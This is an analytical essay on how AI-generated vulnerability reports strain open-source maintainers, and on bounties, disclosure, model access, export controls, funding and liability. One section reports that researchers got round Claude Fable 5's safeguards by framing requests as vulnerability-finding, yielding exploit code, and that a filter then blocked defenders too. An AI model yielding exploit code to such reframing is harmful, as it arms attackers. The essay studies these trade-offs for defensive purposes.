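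A bug bounty makes junk reports profitable once they are cheap to write. Suppose a report costs $1 in model fees and has a 2% chance of earning $500. The sender makes an average of $9 per report. If the project needs two hours to check each one, it spends 100 hours for every report it accepts. The curl project ended its bounty, writing in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* that rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

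Within weeks, the complaint had shifted from junk reports to the number of reports. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. By late May, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day. If each took four hours, 365 reports a year would take 1,460 hours, which is most of a full-time job, not counting any work on new features.

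Other projects describe the same change. Maintainers from nearly 30 projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, answered an informal poll Stenberg ran on the social network Mastodon. Those flooded with reports were more likely to reply, so the poll shows that the problem is widespread but can't be used to estimate the share of projects affected. OpenSSL has a firmer number. Its team told Infosecurity Magazine, for *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

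Stenberg credits better AI tools for the end of junk reports, since projects that changed nothing about their reporting process also stopped getting them. Ending curl's bounty may still have helped. Google's reward programme for open-source software did pay for reports, and TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped taking submissions on 1 October 2026 after a sharp increase in invalid and irrelevant ones. Google plans to reconsider in early 2027.

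GitHub has kept its bounty but now requires a working proof of concept, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). This moves some of the checking to the sender, but it will filter out less than it once would have, since a proof of concept now takes only "a prompt or two", according to Stenberg. Strict rules also burden honest researchers. In the same article, Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, complained that slow reviews and a failure to recognise proven researchers were discouraging people from reporting original work.

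### The cost of a correct report

A good report takes longer to handle than a bad one. In the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that a good one takes hours to days, mostly to understand the problem and decide whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. The repair is usually quick. The slides also quote Contrast Security, which sells security software, on a scan of a 1.8-million-line business application. The scan cost 315 dollars in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. An engineer's review of the findings, at half an hour each, cost 128,000 dollars, about 400 times as much as the scan. Pesoli and colleagues include the same imbalance in their cost formula.

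Anderson foresaw the overload in 2001 with an imaginary contest over a product that contains a million bugs. Paddy, an attacker, tests it for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, a government defender, has ten million hours of testing. Anderson says Brian would find 100,000 bugs in a year and have a 10% chance of finding Paddy's, but by then he would have sent Microsoft so many reports that it had stopped reading them. Anderson's figures for Brian are ten times too high. At the rates he assumes, Brian would find only 10,000 bugs and have a 1% chance of finding Paddy's. The correction makes the defender's position worse, because even ten million hours of testing would nearly always miss the attacker's bug.

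AI has made Brian's kind of search affordable to thousands of people, and volunteers now read much of what they send. Stenberg wrote in May that this work had become a health concern. He said more companies should pay for support so that curl could hire developers, though few were expected to respond.

In July 2026 the project tested that expectation by accident. It refused all vulnerability reports for the month, after announcing the pause two weeks earlier in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026). Paying customers kept their support, so companies that depended on curl had a reason to sign a contract. None did, and in *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) took this to mean that commercial users were not worried. The example of the clinics suggests another explanation, that each company hoped somebody else would pay. Large companies may also need more than the seven weeks between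 the announcement and the end of the pause to approve a contract.

The pause also showed that rules have little force over unpaid people. curl assigns its own entries in the CVE catalogue, whose rules require a response within 72 hours to some critical flaws. Stenberg told the catalogue's administrators that curl would ignore such reports and that they could make an emergency entry themselves, which they never needed to do.

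### Slower disclosure and shorter secrets

Anthropic says several maintainers told it in the spring that they had no spare capacity, and that some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. The request is reasonable for a maintainer with a full queue, but slower reporting leaves flaws unpatched for longer, and others may find them in the meantime.

Some maintainers have drawn the opposite conclusion and want to spend less effort on secrecy. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, calls embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Valsorda, a former head of security for the Go programming language, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). Valsorda used to teach new colleagues that they owed outside researchers a quick reply for sharing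 a rare insight and keeping it confidential. Now that both maintainers and attackers can get the insight from a language model, Valsorda argues, the hard part is working out which findings are real.

But this argument is also a reason to keep flaws secret. If attackers too have long lists of doubtful findings, a public report of a confirmed flaw saves them the work of checking. An embargo helps least with heavily searched software such as Linux, where the same flaw may be reported several times in a week, and more with a small library that few people scan. In either case, it helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare a release. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that agents can build exploits from public clues, so projects need to patch and release faster.

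### Why maintainers keep the final decision

If people are the bottleneck, a project could let agents accept patches by themselves. Stenberg refuses to do this for curl, although the project uses AI heavily. AI scanners led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May. AI reviewers also often find one or two more problems in a complicated change after human reviewers have finished.

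The objection is partly about quality, since human reviewers catch different mistakes from automatic ones and keep a change consistent with the rest of the design. Stenberg says automatic reviewers have not been able to replace them. The objection is also about responsibility, since a maintainer who has read the code can debug it later and answer for it to users. Reading the code would still have those benefits if an agent's patches were as good as a person's, so better benchmark scores alone may not change such a maintainer's mind. They might be enough for a company with a hundred similar internal programs and nobody who knows any of them well.

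Incentives also contribute to the reluctance. Maintainers get blamed for merging a bad patch but rarely for leaving a good one waiting, because nobody can tell which attack it would have prevented.

### Safeguards that refuse defenders

AI models may refuse to help defenders who want to use them. Developers train models and add filters to block requests that would help attackers, and a defender's request to find a vulnerability looks much like an attacker's.

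In June 2026 this problem affected Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model, released with extra safeguards. Researchers at Amazon got round the safeguards by asking the model to identify vulnerabilities in software, and in one case it wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. A software maintainer would treat the same output as a bug report with a proof of concept. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked users to a weaker model. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic admitted the filter might also catch harmless requests more often.

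If 99 of every 100 people who use the technique are defenders, a filter that detects only the technique will block 99 defenders for each attacker it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacker could do with the stronger model and how much the defenders lose by using the weaker one. Anthropic's tests suggest both were small here, because weaker models could find the same flaws.

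A developer can avoid this trade-off by checking who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some safeguards for security professionals, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified defenders access to a specialised model. Such checks are easier to pass for people with an employer and a track record than for a student or a volunteer who maintains one small software library under a pseudonym.

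### The queue for the strongest models

Anthropic has kept its strongest models for selected defenders. In June it added roughly 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, all of which had to meet security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A researcher quoted by IT Brew called it a "huge, open question" how much the programme would help those with fewer resources. A hospital that cannot install patches on time is unlikely to pass a strict security check, so the requirement tends to exclude the organisations that most need help. But it also reduces the risk that a thief could break into a careless partner and use the model.

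The programme also had a route for open-source projects. Stenberg signed a contract for access but was still waiting for it weeks later. Somebody else eventually ran the model on curl and sent the results. Stenberg had no time to experiment with prompts and did not much mind. In the autumn curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important projects on its own machines and sends them the findings. Stenberg says the project was accepted quickly. This kind of service avoids the risk of giving outsiders access to the model, but it sends more findings to the same reviewers.

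### The nineteen-day shutdown

Governments can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026, after a government review of the Amazon findings, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the more capable version with fewer safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals, even those inside the US. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

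The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5, the model more useful to defenders, again from 26 June. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported in July that access was still limited to approved US institutions, so partners abroad went without it for longer than nineteen days.

The order was an unpublished letter, so users had no warning and no public rule to plan around. During the same period, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

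The government had grounds to act quickly if it believed that a newly released model could produce exploits on request. Anthropic replied that many other models could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report. If that is right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could use those models, but it interrupted every defender who had built a process around Fable 5. Open-weight models remained available to both sides. Shortly after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which US government evaluators judged comparable to an American model from about six months earlier. A defender could keep such a model as a backup that no government can switch off, although National Law Review warns that Chinese models carry legal risks.

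It is hard to predict what will happen next time because the US has since written a framework for reviewing new models but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with other governments. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable and proposes, as a compromise, that the government keep its tests secret but publish the level of ability that triggers them, much as it once published the encryption key lengths that fell under export controls. A hospital's supplier would then at least know which of its tools might become unavailable.

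### The argument over early access

Anthropic argued for letting defenders go first because it expected other companies to have equally capable models soon. It also wrote in May that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. It reasoned that a few months' lead would let the makers of the most widely used software fix it before attackers caught up. Everybody else uses that software, so a clinic would benefit without using the model, provided it installed the patches.

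The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts much of this. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the launch a publicity success and pointed out that the security company AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper public models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) added that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked odd, and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

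The complaint about secrecy is fair, because outsiders could not check most of the totals at the time. Anthropic had also required its partners to keep their findings inside the programme. It relaxed that rule in May, and Quartz (2026) reports that partners may now share findings and tools with regulators, maintainers and the public if they follow responsible disclosure. Details of an unpatched flaw must still stay private, so no policy could immediately release everything Schneier wants.

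Schneier also wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. That claim is too strong for the evidence. Rediscovering a known vulnerability can be much easier than finding it first, especially for someone who knows which file to examine, and settling the question would require the withheld data.

The objections also weaken each other. If public models find nearly the same flaws as Mythos, small organisations lose little by waiting for access, and the programme's head start is worth little. If Mythos is much better, both the head start and a place on the list are valuable. Mosk found that disclosures more than doubled at US firms with early access relative to firms without it. This suggests that Mythos is much better, although the firms with early access may also have tried harder.

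In April, Schneier thought defenders looking for flaws to fix had an advantage over attackers, who must also turn the flaws they find into exploits. He expected that advantage to shrink as stronger models reached the public. Reports of automated attacks in November suggest that it has shrunk.

### Money for maintainers

The most direct remedy is to pay the people who do the work. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits. It also donated $2.5 million in cash to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, argues that unless maintainers have free access to the best models, only rich organisations will be able to defend themselves. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which is a partner in the programme and received the $2.5 million on behalf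 of the two groups.

Credits can cover searches, triage and draft patches, but not a maintainer's living expenses. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May, so the cash donations come to less than 4,000 dollars per project, or less than 40 hours of review at 100 dollars an hour. Funding a few full-time reviewers shared between projects might achieve more than dividing the money evenly, but the sum is small compared with the volume of findings.

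The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that disclosing flaws without supporting the projects that must fix them is likely to fail. It also calls for research on how funding changes a project's security practices. Without such research, donors cannot report how many fixes their money produced.

Companies can also give labour. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Checking even 2,000 findings at half an hour each would have taken the maintainers 1,000 hours. The time saved is measurable, but a full test would also record how many of the 99 problems the projects fixed and how quickly.

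Between May and July 2026, technology companies and foundations announced at least five new coalitions to help open-source projects, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell. These coalitions may overcome the clinics' problem, because members share a cost that none would pay alone. However, five separate coalitions could all end up contacting the same maintainer.

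### Government prizes and clearinghouses

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used public money to create tools that no single vendor had enough reason to build. Each task in the final cost about 152 dollars on average, according to CERT-EU. The contest showed that autonomous repair was possible, and other researchers could study the finalists' code. But a prize pays for a demonstration, and somebody else has to maintain the winning system. In the PatchBench tests about a year later, the leading entrants' systems did worse than the best general-purpose coding agents.

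In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect vulnerabilities and speed up repairs for open-source software and critical infrastructure. Central coordination could reduce duplicate reports and direct money to the flaws that matter most. However, Anderson's paper describes how an intelligence agency that learns of a flaw can either report it to protect its own citizens or keep it to spy on foreigners. The agency gets credit for successful operations but may never hear about foreign attacks on its own country through the same flaw. Gold Eagle involves the Defense Department as well as civilian agencies, so its value to defenders depends partly on whether members must pass on every flaw they receive.

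### Liability and reporting duties

Lawyers have long held that liability should fall on whoever can best manage a risk. In the clinic example, a law that made the vendor pay a tenth of its customers' losses would add 20,000 dollars to the vendor's expected cost. The vendor would then gain by spending 5,000 dollars to fund the maintainer's patch and ship it.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act sets binding security requirements for products with digital elements. Vendors have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since September 2026, and must comply fully by December 2027. CERT-EU expects the Act to encourage vendors to maintain products throughout their lives, but it is too early to measure any effect on repairs. Reporting alone changes vendors' incentives only if customers or regulators act on the reports, so the full requirements probably matter more.

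A duty on vendors can help volunteers if vendors respond by paying for the libraries they use, but vendors could also respond by sending maintainers more scan results and requests for urgent fixes. Stenberg notes that open-source projects usually promise nothing and have no legal obligation to repair flaws, so a vendor that needs a dependable response has to buy one or employ someone who can write the patch.

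### Guidance and safer languages

CERT-EU also advises organisations to take steps that do not depend on the vendor: removing unneeded services from the internet, dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and aiming to fix critical flaws on exposed systems within days. It also recommends shared protection services, which can add a firewall rule for a new flaw within hours. These suit small organisations because one provider writes the rule for thousands of customers who already pay for the service. Publishing this advice costs little, but the clinics that most need it may have nobody to carry it out.

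Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language would remove a whole class of flaws, including the one in the copying loop. Anderson suggested in 2001 that one new compiler might similarly eliminate every stack overflow, a common memory error. The difficulty is again who would pay for the work. curl has 176,000 lines of C, and its developers have written or rewritten each line about four times on average. It runs on more than 110 operating systems and 28 kinds of processor. An AI system could produce a first translation cheaply, but the maintainers would have to learn the new code, keep it working on all those systems and find any mistakes the translation introduced.

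Stenberg says writing the initial code is a small part of the job compared with maintaining it for decades. A rewrite therefore makes most sense for a new component or one that its owner already pays staff to maintain. For a volunteer project, compiler checks like those CodeMender added to libwebp may be a better choice, because they protect the existing code.

### Who would pay for a provably secure agent

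Buyers can see when a patch arrives, but they have much more trouble telling whether an agent would resist an attack that has not happened yet. Anderson explains the consequence with an argument about used cars. If good cars are worth 3,000 dollars, bad ones are worth 1,000 and buyers cannot tell them apart, buyers will offer the average of 2,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the market fills with bad ones.

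Agents could follow the same pattern. Suppose a customer would pay 100 dollars a month for a secure agent and 60 for an ordinary one, and the two cost 90 and 50 dollars to provide. If half the agents on sale are secure and all make the same promises, the customer will pay 80, the average of the two values. That doesn't cover the cost of providing a secure agent, so its maker leaves the market and the price falls to 60.

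The real position may be worse, because customers who try an agent can see how many tasks it finishes, but a trial rarely includes a serious attack. CaMeL and Fides completed noticeably fewer tasks than undefended agents in most tests, so the safer product can look inferior. Software companies also want to attract developers, and Anderson points out that compulsory security makes developers' work harder. Microsoft treats unlabelled tool output as trusted by default, which fits this explanation because a stricter default would break more of the programs that developers connect.

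An organisation has the strongest reason to pay for defence when it bears the loss itself. A bank that must refund fraudulent payments would want proof that an email cannot make its agent change a payee. A software company would want similar proof for an agent that holds the keys to its release system. Both can also define a few dangerous actions exactly, which makes a proof more useful and reduces the loss of flexibility.

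The incentive to pay for defence is much weaker when the victim is somebody else. Anderson cites an observation that people whose hijacked computers took part in attacks on large websites might spend 100 dollars to protect their own machines but would hardly spend one to protect Amazon. Likewise, a small firm may lose less than its customer does when its agent leaks the customer's letters, and a firm may lose nothing when its hijacked agent attacks strangers.

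Buyers could use independent certificates to identify secure agents, but somebody has to pay the evaluator. Under the Orange Book scheme, the US government evaluated products it intended to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories for evaluations, so they had a reason to look for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them.

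A machine-checked proof removes part of this problem, because a buyer can run the proof checker without trusting the vendor's laboratory. The vendor could still choose an easy theorem. It might prove that its agent never calls a forbidden tool, when the buyer's main worry is an allowed payment to the wrong account. Large buyers could prevent this by writing the required property into their contracts before vendors bid. Governments are well placed to do so, as they were with the Orange Book, and insurers could do it by charging lower premiums for agents that meet a standard the insurers have written.

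A certificate can leave the user worse off. Anderson warns that a court may be less willing to let a customer examine a certified system for faults. Suppose a customer's payment agent sends money to a thief and the bank produces a proof that the agent is secure. If the court assumes that the customer approved the payment, the customer is in the same position as the British cash-machine users, and the bank has less reason to check what the proof leaves out.
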